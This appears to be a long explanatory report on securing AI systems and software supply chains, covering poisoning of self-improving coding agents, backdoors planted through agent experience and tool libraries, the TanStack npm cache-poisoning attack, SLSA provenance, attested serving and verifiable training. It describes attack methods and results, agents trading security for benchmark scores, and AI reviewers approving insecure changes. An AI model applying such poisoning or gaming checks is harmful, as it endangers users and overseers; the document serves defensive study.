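The fifth was a deliberate backdoor, a few extra lines that made a function return all its records when a request contained a certain keyword. Even when the tests required the backdoor, it carried over to new tasks in only one run of DGM with Qwen, where it appeared in 12 of 30 solutions. SICA and Hyperagents correctly diagnosed why they were failing the tests, but didn't turn the backdoor into a general rule. Roesner and Kohno think the models treated it as a peculiarity of one program. Turning off certificate checking, by contrast,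 is a common habit that models have seen many times.

This is good news for defenders, because a backdoor with a secret keyword would be much more useful to a particular attacker than a common weakness that anyone can exploit. But common weaknesses can still do a lot of damage. In two further experiments, the researchers poisoned all three systems with other common insecure coding practices. One was skipping the signature check on JSON Web Tokens, which many websites use to confirm who a user is. Without that check, an attacker could forge a token and log in as someone else. The poisoned agents made this mistake in 43 of 48 solutions with DGM, 35 with Hyperagents and 15 with SICA.

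The other experiment involved loading YAML, a format for configuration files. All 30 of DGM's solutions loaded the files in a way that could let an attacker run code. Hyperagents and SICA used a less dangerous but still risky method in 23 and 9 of 30 solutions, respectively.

All these flaws are easy to spot. An ordinary code scanner could find an instruction to turn off certificate checking, or the setting itself in the finished code. Roesner and Kohno expect attackers to try subtler flaws, but note that subtlety can make the attack less likely to work. The agents had trouble generalising from program-specific flaws, which are the ones a scanner would be most likely to miss.

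### Further practice does not reliably remove the flaw

Roesner and Kohno tested whether the flaw would persist as Thompson's backdoor did. They took one contaminated agent from each system, let it continue to evolve on a different benchmark, and then gave it the same 30 neutral attempts as before.

| Benchmark for further evolution | DGM, Qwen | SICA, Qwen | Hyperagents, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
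| Poisoned, as before | 29 of 30 flawed | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean version | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Designed to remove this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean benchmark made no difference because code without the certificate check also passes when the certificates are valid. The instruction did not lower the agent's score, so the agent had no reason to remove it.

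The failure of the security benchmark is more worrying. The researchers used CWEval, which tests whether code is both correct and secure, and added a task about certificates. Like the rest of CWEval, the task didn't mention HTTPS or security, and the program received the web address only when it ran. Without those cues, the contaminated agents often wrote the code normally and passed about half the time, so the task put little pressure on them to change their instructions. SICA ended with a perfect score on this benchmark but still wrote the flaw in all 30 neutral solutions.

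The researchers then wrote a benchmark in the style of the poisoned one, with tests that failed any code that skipped the check. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA made it conditional, which made all 30 solutions safe, but the instruction remained and might affect other work. DGM built a second, safe tool but kept the insecure one and sometimes still used it.

These results suggest that a defender who doesn't know what tampering to look for can't count on further practice to remove it from an agent. A defender who knows enough to design the right benchmark may not need one, since she could search the scaffold for the bad instruction and delete it. A targeted benchmark would still be useful for checking that the deletion worked.

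### How long would a flaw survive?

A simple illustration shows how persistence in these agents differs from persistence in Thompson's compiler. Suppose a flaw has the same probability *p* of surviving each generation, whatever happened in earlier ones. Its probability of surviving *n* generations is then

P(survival) = *p*ⁿ

If *p* is 0.9, the flaw has a 59% chance of surviving five generations and a 12% chance of surviving twenty. For Thompson's compiler, *p* was 1 as long as the copying worked, so the backdoor would survive any number of generations.

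The 0.9 is an invented figure, and the experiments are too small to estimate the real value. On both the clean and general security benchmarks, the flaw survived four further generations of SICA and five of Hyperagents, for a total of 18 generations. If *p* had been 0.9, the chance of this would have been only about 15%, so the true value under those conditions may have been higher.

But *p* for a given flaw varies with what the agent practises on, as the targeted benchmark showed. Unlike Thompson's code, an instruction in a scaffold doesn't copy itself. It survives only because the agent has no reason to delete it, so a major rewrite for some other purpose could remove it by accident.

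### Flaws that make copies of themselves

The formula also assumes that only one copy of the flaw exists. Some agents save tools in a shared library and look there for examples when they write new ones. These agents can copy a flaw from the library into new tools, so the number of copies may grow from one generation to the next.

In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether tampering persists in this way, using six models. They planted eight malicious tools in a library of 232 harmless ones and gave coding agents 153 tasks based on real software problems. The agents could read the planted tools but not run them. Even so, the agents copied malicious code into new tools of their own and saved those tools on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model.

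The team then removed the planted tools and continued for five rounds, each time replacing half of the library with tools the agents had written. After the fifth round, Qwen3-Coder-Next was still producing malicious tools on 68% of tasks and Gemma-4 on 29.4%. Devstral's rate held steady, GPT-OSS's fell slowly, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and MiniMax's returned to baseline immediately.

Wu and colleagues explain these outcomes with a model that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. The average number of new infected tools that each infected tool produces in the next round is

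ρ = *c* × *q* × φ

where *c* is the probability that an agent copies the malicious code after retrieving the tool, *q* is the average number of times agents retrieve it in a round, and φ is the share of new tools that stay in the library. If ρ is below 1, the infection eventually dies out. If it is above 1, the infection can keep spreading. With invented values of 0.5, 4 and 0.6, for example, ρ would be 1.2, and 100 infected tools would on average produce 120 in the next round. The share of tools that agents copy can therefore be well below 100% without stopping the spread.

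The model helps explain why the infection persisted with Qwen, which wrote general-purpose tools that kept turning up in searches for unrelated tasks. It wrongly predicted that the infection would keep spreading with DeepSeek. Wu and colleagues think DeepSeek's copies were useful for too few tasks and crowded one another out of the search results.

The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. The agents had to write a new tool for every task, the researchers had chosen tasks that suited the library, and the planted code came with prominent comments telling readers to copy it. Even without those comments or the other features designed to encourage copying, DeepSeek copied the code on 11.1% of tasks.

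*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after the theory that living things pass on traits they acquire during their lives. An agent's saved experience goes directly to its successors, whether or not it improves their scores. Poisoned content in a shared library or memory may therefore depend less on benchmark scores to persist than the instructions in Roesner and Kohno's experiments did.

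### Does the poison have to dominate the practice tasks?

Roesner and Kohno's benchmarks contained only poisoned tasks, so their experiments don't show whether a few such tasks hidden in a large, ordinary benchmark would have the same effect. Nobody appears to have replicated the experiments yet, but related work suggests that mixing poisoned tasks with many ordinary ones may not protect an agent much.

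Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, studied systems that turn records of past work into written instructions for future work. They added three false records to 27 genuine ones. The unwanted behaviour ended up in the new instructions in 546 of 600 trials with one system, SkillClaw, and in 369 of 600 with another, Trace2Skill. The attack on SkillClaw still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials when the three false records were among 100. A single false record worked much less often, because the systems look for recurring patterns.

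These figures cover only what the systems wrote down. Chen and colleagues did not test whether agents would follow the instructions. The agents might not, since gpt-oss-120b built an insecure tool and then ignored it.

In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured agents' final behaviour after adding 20 poisoned tasks to 40 or 50 clean ones. The poisoned tasks were meant to make an agent misbehave only when it saw a trigger. Across four systems and three sets of spreadsheet and document tasks, the agents produced the unwanted output in an average of 79.6% of tests with the trigger, while their accuracy on normal tasks fell by only about one percentage point. A simpler attack, from *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026), had a 37.6% success rate in the same comparison.

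In most of these tests, the agent added the unwanted output to a correct answer. Making the answer itself wrong was harder. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than the Claude model in Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the trigger made 54.1% of the agent's otherwise correct answers wrong.

Lin and colleagues' attack requires the attacker to rehearse on a copy of the self-modifying system to find wording that works. That is possible when the system's code is public, and the attack often succeeded even when the rehearsal used a different model from the real target. A company that keeps its improvement process private would be harder to attack this way. About a third of the tasks were also poisoned, far more than an outsider could expect to contribute to a large benchmark. Neither team tested whether agents would write security flaws into software, so the question Roesner and Kohno left open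 is only partly answered.

### Would a reviewer stop the change?

SICA has a review step that might have prevented the attack. Three copies of its model, each with different instructions, comment on every proposed change. In the runs with Qwen, all three supported turning off certificate checks every time. Their comments covered complexity and testing but included no security objection.

In the run with Sonnet, the part of SICA that writes improvements described the rule as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the original rule remained. The process gave more weight to passing the tests than to the problem the agent had identified.

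Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer to a Qwen run and instructed it to veto anything insecure. In the first generation, the reviewer approved the rule on the grounds that the rule applied only to test environments, and half of the neutral solutions were flawed. In the next generation, it objected that the agent was trading security for a higher score, and all of the solutions were safe.

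Even the second decision was partly unsound. The reviewer recommended trying a connection with the certificate check and, if that failed, connecting without it. This would offer little protection, because an impostor's bad certificate would make the first attempt fail, and the second would then go through. The neutral solutions happened to be safe even though the advice was not. The reviewer used the same model as the agent, so a different model might do better. A veto that ignores benchmark scores would also remove some of the pressure to approve.

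Wu and colleagues had more success with a four-line warning in the agent's standing instructions, which told it not to copy code just because a comment said it was required. This cut the share of tasks on which agents saved malicious tools to at most 6.7%, and to under 2% in the main tests, without significantly reducing the number of tasks completed. But the warning was written for this particular attack, and an attacker could try a method that doesn't rely on such comments. Wu and colleagues therefore also proposed keeping tools written by agents out of the searchable library until a trusted person has approved them.

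*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes how self-modifying agents can become less safe without any attacker, for example by pursuing a goal so intently that they neglect safety rules. A bad instruction is therefore not proof of an attack, and a developer should look for dangerous changes whether or not she suspects tampering.

Recovery is easier here than after an attack on a model's weights, because people can read the scaffold. A developer who has kept the original scaffold can go back to it, though she will lose the useful improvements made since. She also has to remove any tools or notes that the contaminated versions saved elsewhere and stop using the suspect benchmark, or the agent may learn the same flaw again.

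## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

To restore a clean version of a compromised agent or model, a developer has to know which copy is clean and what went into it. Signatures and provenance records can help. A valid signature ties a file to a key, and a provenance record describes the process and inputs that produced the file. Neither shows that the source code was harmless or that nobody tampered with the process.

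An accurate provenance record for Thompson's login program would have named the clean source code and the official compiler, and the program would still have had a backdoor. Similarly, in May 2026 an attacker used the release process of TanStack, a family of web-development libraries, to publish 84 malicious package versions with valid signatures and accurate provenance.

### How a build gets its signature

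An attestation is a signed statement about a file, a process or a machine. Many projects write attestations in the in-toto format, which identifies a file by its hash and records a claim about it, such as which system built it.

In-toto can also cover a whole series of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A verifier checks that the right party signed each record and that the files leaving one step are the same as those entering the next. The hashes won't match if someone swaps a file between testing and packaging, but they will still match if someone tampers with the file during a step, because the record contains the hash of the tampered file.

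Sigstore, a free signing service, deals with a different problem. A developer who keeps the same private key for years gives thieves a long time to steal it. Sigstore uses temporary keys instead. In an automated build, it works like this:

1. The build platform gives the job a short-lived identity token, which names the code repository and the workflow (the file of instructions for the job).
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
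3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that repository and workflow for a few minutes.
4. The job signs the package, enters the signature in a public log called Rekor, and throws away the private key.

Anyone who downloads the package can check the signature, the certificate and the log entry. The project's maintainers can also watch the log for signatures they didn't expect. But Fulcio can't verify who is using a token, so anyone who gets one before it expires can obtain a genuine certificate in the project's name.

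### The SLSA levels

How much a provenance record is worth depends on how hard it would be for an attacker to influence it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry standard that grades this. The current version is 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025. SLSA's *Build* defines these levels for the build process:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
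|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A provenance record, which need not be signed | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong version, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | Makes it hard to tamper with the build itself |

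Version 1.2 added a separate set of levels for source code, because even a perfectly secure build will package a malicious change. At the highest level, Level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch, which is a restricted version of the code, such as the one the project releases from.

The SLSA specification also lists the standard's limits. SLSA doesn't measure the quality of the code, and it can't help if the producer is malicious. A package's level doesn't cover its dependencies, so a Level 3 package can contain components with no provenance. SLSA's current work includes draft levels for dependencies, under which a company would keep signed records of how it checked each outside package it took in.

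These methods could have stopped some of the earlier attacks on coding tools. The attacker who replaced the Claude Code extension had a Cursor credential but no reported access to Anthropic's systems. If Cursor's editor had required a valid signature from Anthropic on the extension's files, it would have rejected the altered copies. Whoever published Cline 2.3.0 used a stolen token, so requiring provenance from Cline's normal release process might have blocked that package. Neither check would have stopped the destructive prompt in Amazon Q, which Amazon shipped in an official release.

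### How the attacker used TanStack's release process

TanStack keeps its code on GitHub, where an outsider can propose a change by copying the project, editing the copy (called a fork) and opening a pull request. On 10 May 2026 the attacker forked TanStack's router project and, according to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), renamed the fork so that people searching for copies of the project would miss it. The next morning the attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build".

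One of TanStack's automated workflows built the code in each pull request to measure how it would affect package size. GitHub normally restricts code from strangers, but this workflow ran without approval and with access that GitHub reserves for the main project. Its author had tried to make the risky part read-only, but that setting did not apply to the cache, where GitHub stores files from one build to speed up later ones.

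The attacker's code put altered files in the cache, where the release workflow would later look for them. About 20 minutes after submitting the malicious code, the attacker replaced it with the project's current code, so that the pull request appeared to change nothing. The attacker then closed the request, but the altered files stayed in the cache.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged a harmless fix from another contributor, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache, and the malware ran during testing. It read an identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish packages directly to the npm registry. TanStack had configured npm to accept these tokens from its release workflow instead of a stored password. The malware made the tests fail, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the malicious packages had already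 been published.

A minute after the first merge, a second one triggered another release run, which published a second batch. Within about six minutes, 42 packages had each received two malicious versions.

OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), reports that when people installed the infected packages, the malware searched for cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the keys used for remote logins. It also republished other packages that the victim maintained, with the malware inside. According to the SLSA project (2026), it spread this way to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the French AI developer Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

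An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50 UTC, roughly half an hour after the first malicious package appeared. TanStack had no alert of its own. npm doesn't let maintainers remove a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's security team to remove most of the packages.

TanStack considers itself lucky that the malware broke the tests, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Thompson's colleagues also noticed the attack in his compiler only because it had a bug.

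### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI was among the companies affected. According to a summary of its disclosure by Sharma, who runs the consultancy Move78 International, the malware reached two employees' devices, and the attacker took a limited amount of credential material from some of OpenAI's internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had compromised customer data, its intellectual property or its published software.

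The stolen material included certificates for signing software, which an attacker might have been able to use to make a fake OpenAI program look genuine. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI worked with platform providers to block such use. OpenAI also reviewed all software notarised with its old certificates (notarisation is a check that Apple runs on Mac programs) and found nothing unexpected. This kind of review requires a complete record of what was signed, and the need for such a record is also the main reason for Sigstore's public log.

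When this happened, OpenAI was already replacing its certificates and tightening its settings because of a March attack on Axios, a JavaScript library. It was making the change in stages and had not yet reached the two devices.

The attackers also breached the monitoring company Grafana Labs and demanded a ransom. In its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), Grafana Labs found that the breach was limited to its GitHub environment, and it hired the security firm Mandiant to do an independent audit. OpenAI's customers have less assurance, because OpenAI said it found no evidence of altered software but, as far as these reports show, relied on its own investigation.

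### Was TanStack's provenance really Level 3?

The malicious packages had valid signatures, and their provenance records correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build machines. Several reports said that the packages had valid SLSA Level 3 provenance, which would mean that the standard's highest build level had failed. The SLSA project disputes the Level 3 claim. The provenance built into npm reaches only Level 2, and the build platform did not provide the isolation that Level 3 requires.

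The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the standard's requirements support that defense. Level 3 forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses. It also requires the platform to keep its signing secrets away from the build. TanStack's release run used a cache that a stranger's code had filled, and malware in the run took the token that gave access to a signing certificate.

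The mistake is easy to make because a valid signature looks the same at either level. The record names the build platform, but whoever checks it has to know how well that platform isolates its builds. Chainguard's *Proven, not promised* describes a system that the company says does meet Level 3. The system runs each build in its own temporary environment and handles signing separately.

Users still have to trust something at Level 3. On GitHub, a project can work towards Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing its own. The SLSA project points out that this moves trust from each project's developers to whoever controls the shared workflow. That is a smaller group to watch, but an attacker who gained control of the workflow could affect every project that used it.

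### Which defences would have stopped the attack?

| Defence | Would it have stopped the TanStack attack? |
|---|---|
| Require a valid signature | No. The attacker obtained genuine ones. |
| Require the expected repository, workflow and build platform | No. All three were correct. |
| Require two people to review source changes | No. TanStack never merged the attacker's code. |
| Keep strangers' code out of workflows with privileged access | Yes. The code could not have reached the release cache. |
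| Isolate builds as Level 3 requires | Yes. The release would not have used the poisoned cache. |
| Publish from a separate job that runs no tests and restores no cache | Yes, but a modified attack could have worked. |
| Have a person approve each release | Probably, if the approver looked at the failed tests. |
| Raise an alert when a failed run publishes something | No, but people would have found out sooner. |

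A separate publishing job would have kept the token away from the malware. But the poisoned files were also present when the workflow built the packages, so a different version of the malware could have changed the packages before the clean publishing job signed and released them. Isolating the builds deals with both problems.

TanStack itself criticised the lack of approval for individual releases. Once a project has set up npm to accept its workflow's tokens, any code that runs in the workflow can publish. A reviewer asked to approve 84 new versions from two runs that had failed their tests would have had good reason to refuse. If the tests had passed and the malware had altered only one package in an ordinary release, the reviewer might have noticed nothing wrong.

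The two runs failed within eight seconds of publishing malicious packages, so a simple alert for runs that fail after publishing could have warned TanStack almost half an hour before the researcher's report. The SLSA project notes that the standard provenance-checking tools don't look at whether the run succeeded.

Source review fails here only because the malicious code was never in the project's source. It would be more useful in a case like Amazon Q, where the attacker changed the code that went into the release. A company therefore needs both source review and build isolation, and a policy that rejects software when the evidence for either is missing.

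Checking all this for every dependency would be a lot of work, so SLSA lets a trusted party examine a package's attestations and sign one statement of the result, called a verification summary, which everybody else can check instead. This makes the party that signs the summaries an attractive target.

TanStack has since removed the type of workflow trigger that let the attacker in, and pinned the third-party components its workflows use to exact versions. Only core maintainers can now change the workflows, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* reports that on 26 June 2026 GitHub closed the route the attacker used to write to the cache, though some other setups remain exposed. GitHub also plans a review period before new packages become available, according to devtake.

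### Forged records and reused names

TanStack's malicious packages had genuine attestations, but the worm may have forged attestations for some of the packages it republished later, according to a finding by the security company Vectra AI that Patch Day Alert reported. It is unclear whether the forgeries would pass a check against Sigstore's public log or only imitated the format. A tool that checks only whether an attestation is present would accept the forgeries either way.

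Another weakness came to light in October 2026. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that npm's system for trusting a project's release workflow identified the repository by its name, which can pass to a new owner, instead of its permanent ID. The security company Bloom found that this exposed more than 1,500 packages to attack, with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

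An attacker could have exploited the flaw without stealing a credential. The attack could have fooled a user who compared the repository's name with the expected one, so a careful policy should also check the permanent ID.

Bloom, which sells protection against this risk, also counted the packages that AI agents install. It found about 70 a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines, not counting dependencies. Even if these figures are several times too high, developers won't check the provenance of every package themselves, so software has to do it and block any package that fails. Bloom says it caught one customer's agent trying to install a package affected by the flaw.

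### Following a coding model from data to deployment

An AI company can apply the same methods to a model. Suppose it trains a new coding model and keeps a signed record at every stage.

| Stage | What the company records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The hash of each data file | Whether any of the documents are poisoned |
| Training code | The exact version, and who reviewed it | Whether the reviewers missed a malicious change |
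| Checkpoint | The hash of the weights, with the data, code and settings behind them | Whether the training really happened as described |
| Evaluation | The results, with the hash of the weights tested | How the model behaves in situations nobody tested |
| Release | A signature on the finished files | Whether the weights were already compromised |
| Deployment | The hash of the weights on each server | Whether the server uses those weights to answer users |

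The records are most useful when someone compares them. If an attacker swaps the weights after the evaluation, the hash of the released file will differ from the hash in the evaluation record. If the company recorded only that "the new model passed", there would be no evaluation hash to compare with the released file's.

Poisoned training data would cause no such mismatch. If an outsider had slipped 250 poisoned documents into the dataset before the company hashed it, every later record would be accurate and every signature valid. The hash would still help once somebody became suspicious, because investigators could use it to confirm that they were searching the data the company had recorded. Likewise, a record of the exact training code would not reveal a hidden change to the loss calculation, but investigators could use it to identify which version to read.

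A large model usually comes as many files. To sign it, the company can hash each file, put the names and hashes in a list and sign the list. The list should include more than the weights. If it leaves out the files that control how the model receives its instructions, an attacker could change them without invalidating the signature.

The deployed copy is often a different file from the one the company signed. Companies commonly convert weights to less precise numbers to make a model cheaper to run, and this changes the hash even without tampering. The conversion therefore needs its own attestation, with the hashes of the weights before and after. Otherwise engineers will get used to mismatched hashes. People who use the model over the internet can't check the signatures or hashes themselves, because they never receive the weights.

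### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a product's components. The SLSA specification compares it to the ingredients list on food, and compares SLSA's own rules to the hygiene and packaging standards that make the list believable. A bill of materials for an AI model would also name the datasets, the model it started from, and any models that wrote or rated its training data.

Such a list would help most after a compromise. Because of the risk of subliminal learning, a company that discovered a compromised model would want to find every later model trained on text it generated. Complete bills of materials would let the company find them with a database search, when engineers might otherwise have to rely on old logs and their own memories.

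A bill of materials includes only what the supplier knows about and is willing to disclose. A supplier may not know that a contractor used an AI model to write its training examples, and AI companies tend to treat their datasets as trade secrets. They could still keep full lists internally or show them to an auditor. But even a full list would omit anything an attacker added secretly, and a correct entry for a poisoned dataset looks like any other.

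### Who wrote this change?

Git, the system most projects use to track changes, is not much help on its own for finding the code that a compromised agent wrote, because people can enter any author name. The malicious commit (a saved set of changes) in the TanStack attack named its author as "claude". TanStack says the attacker made up this identity and that it wasn't Anthropic's model. A reviewer used to seeing an AI system's name in the project history might not have questioned it.

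Some coding agents add a line to commit messages that names them as co-author. This is useful for honest record-keeping, but the line is only text, so a developer can add it to code they wrote themselves or delete it from code an agent wrote.

Signing the commit is better, though the signature may identify only the developer. An agent on her machine often works through her account and can sign with her key. A company could give each agent its own key and record the model version, the scaffold version, and who approved the change. Even then, the record would not show why the agent wrote what it did. If a stranger's bug report had tricked the agent into adding a flaw, the record would still correctly list the agent as the author.

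Investigators would need the session transcript to discover that. Keeping transcripts has its own dangers, as Cursor found when an attacker got into a store of old agent sessions, some of which still contained passwords. A company can reduce the risk by removing credentials before storing transcripts, and by keeping a separate copy of each transcript's hash so that it can detect later changes.

Authorship also affects what counts as review. SLSA's highest source level calls for two trusted people. If that requirement is read literally, an engineer who approves code from her own agent counts as only one person, and having a second agent check the code does not add a second person.

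## Can a training run or a running model be verified?

A signed provenance record for a model states that the company produced the weights with the listed code and data, and that the servers answering users' requests run only those weights. The signature can't prove either claim. An attacker can exploit the first gap by interfering with training, or the second by swapping the finished weights.

Checking which weights a server runs is easier than checking where they came from, because the approved file can serve as a reference. Checking their origin means establishing what thousands of processors did over weeks or months. Proposed methods range from rerunning parts of the training to mathematical proofs. Forgers have defeated one of the methods that need the least computation, and the most rigorous method can take about a thousand times as long as the training it checks.

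### Is the server running the approved weights?

An attacker who replaces the stored weights with a backdoored copy changes the file's hash. A server would stop this attack if it hashed the weights when loading them and refused to start unless the hash was on a signed list.

The comparison should happen as late as possible, after any conversion of the weights and on every machine that holds part of the model. Even then, it checks the weights only as they are loaded, and an intruder who controls the server could alter them in memory afterward.

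An attacker may not need to change the main model file. With LoRA fine-tuning, a backdoor can be in the separate file of additional weights that the server loads alongside the approved model. An attacker could also change the routing settings to send one customer's requests to a different model. The signed list therefore also has to include the additional weights and the settings.

A bigger problem is that the server reports on itself. Software under an attacker's control can return the right hash whatever it has loaded, much as Thompson's compiler printed clean intermediate text for anyone who asked. Users can rely on the report only if it comes from something the attacker doesn't control.

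### Attested serving

A trusted execution environment is an area of a chip that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. The chip can also sign a statement about the software in that area, and a user far away can check it. This is remote attestation, and it typically works like this:

1. The chip's maker gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
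2. When software starts in the protected area, the chip computes its hash.
3. The user's program sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the hash, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
4. The user's program checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with the one it expects. It then encrypts its request so that only the software in the protected area can read it.

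The attested software has to load the weights, hash them, and add the hash to what the chip signs. A user who knows what this software does can then be fairly confident about which model will answer.

Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the GPU needs its own protected mode and attestation. The user's program also has to confirm that the attested processor and GPU are handling its request together. Otherwise, an attacker could present an attestation from an uncompromised GPU while a different one processes the request.

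*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes trusted execution environments as fast, but notes that users have to trust the hardware vendor and the implementation. They have to trust the vendor to design the isolation without serious flaws, ship sound firmware, protect the keys it uses to issue certificates, and never certify a fake chip. A company that adopts attested serving trusts a chip maker instead of its own administrators, which may be a good exchange but still leaves a root of trust in place.

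The signing keys in the chips are also a weak point. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. With that key, the attacker can run any model on an ordinary computer and sign a statement that a genuine chip is running the approved one. The chip's maker can revoke the key, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

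Physical access makes such a theft easier. Whoever houses the machines can open them and attach equipment to the wires between the processor and its memory. Encrypting the memory helps, but if the chip always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way, an observer can recognise repeated values and may be able to work out secrets from them. (The ECB setting in the poisoned code-completion experiments has a similar flaw.) Attestation therefore protects better against someone who breaks in over the network than against the building's owner or a technician who works there.

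The same hardware could attest a training run by signing a statement that certain code processed certain data and produced certain weights. Nobody would have to repeat the training to check this. But every chip in the cluster would need to run in the protected mode, which Srivastava and colleagues say slows the work down, and one extracted key would again be enough to forge the statement.

### Replaying part of a training run

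A training run updates the weights in a long series of steps, each using one batch of data. Anyone with the complete state before a step can repeat that step and should get the same result. The state includes the weights, the optimiser's running averages (which determine the size and direction of each change), the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator.

An auditor can check a run by repeating only parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a procedure in which the trainer divides the run into segments, saves a checkpoint at each boundary, and commits to the checkpoints by publishing a hash that covers them all. The usual tool is a Merkle tree, which hashes each checkpoint, then hashes those hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Changing any checkpoint would change the root. With a few of the intermediate hashes, the trainer can later prove that a particular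 checkpoint was among the originals.

A random draw determines which segments the auditor will check. It takes place only after the commitment, because a trainer who knew the choice in advance could do those segments honestly and fake the others. For each chosen segment, the trainer hands over the starting checkpoint and the list of batches. The auditor then reruns the segment and compares the result with the trainer's checkpoint for the end of that segment.

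Spot checks work well against a trainer who cheats a lot, such as a contractor who skipped much of the work. If the contractor faked half the segments, 20 random checks would miss all of the fakes only about once in a million times. Spot checks work poorly against a saboteur, who may need to alter much less. If an attacker slipped extra data into just one of 1,000 segments, 20 checks would have a 2% chance of finding it.

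*SciCheck* also doesn't require the two results to be identical. It calculates

error = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the weights at the start of the segment, w′ the weights the trainer claims to have reached, and ŵ the weights the auditor reached. An error of 0.01 means that the gap between the two results is 1% of the distance the weights moved during the segment. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a limit, which she sets by rerunning segments of her own honest training and adding a margin.

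### Why honest reruns disagree

The auditor needs this margin because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. In ordinary arithmetic, the order in which one adds numbers makes no difference. With rounding, it can. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

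65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the format has no way to write −65,503, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and combines the partial results. Different GPU models split the work differently, so they round at different points. Badash and colleagues computed the product of the same two lists of four numbers on two Nvidia GPUs. The A100 returned the correct answer, 0.0020, and the L40S returned 0.

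Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so these differences build up. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of GPU, and the weights diverged even though the software version, random seed and settings for deterministic operation were the same. Comparing hashes of the weights can't distinguish such differences from tampering, because a change in the last digit of one weight alters the hash as completely as a backdoor would.

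### Making the numbers match

Srivastava and colleagues solve this by having the trainer calculate with more digits than she needs, round off the extra ones after each layer of the model, and record some of the roundings. The differences between GPUs first appear in the extra digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails to remove them when a value is almost exactly halfway between two permitted values. If the task were to round to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while another got 2.5001 and rounded up to 3. The trainer therefore records which way she rounded the values near a halfway point, and the auditor copies her choice when the two machines would otherwise round differently.

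They tested this on ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and on GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million. The final weights matched exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. But the trainer can't predict which values those will be, so she has to record far more, around 20 MB per GPT-2 step after compression. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

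A dishonest trainer could misuse the record by choosing the roundings that led to the model she liked best. Her choice is limited because she still has to use the agreed data and settings, and the models she can choose from differ only slightly. Srivastava and colleagues argue that she couldn't insert a backdoor of her choice this way, though they say the possibilities need more study.

A stricter approach is to make every machine do the arithmetic in the same order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gensyn, a company that builds software for decentralised AI training, did this for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn's software, RepOps, adds the numbers in every sum in a fixed order, treats extremely small numbers the same way on all hardware, and calculates each random number from a seed and a position, so that the result doesn't depend on how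 the machine divides the work. The order of the training data also doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.

OPEN-1B's training took 80,957 steps on 48 GPUs. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for each step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can rerun a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and compare the result bit for bit. The run stopped and restarted several times, and Gensyn's engineers confirmed each restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps.

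Training took about five times as long as it would have with standard, optimised software, and hashing added another six seconds per step. The company could therefore train on only a tenth as much text as the makers of the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and its model averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with OLMo's 31.9. Donaghy and colleagues expect to nearly eliminate the hashing time, but a leading AI company would be unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown for the sake of an audit.

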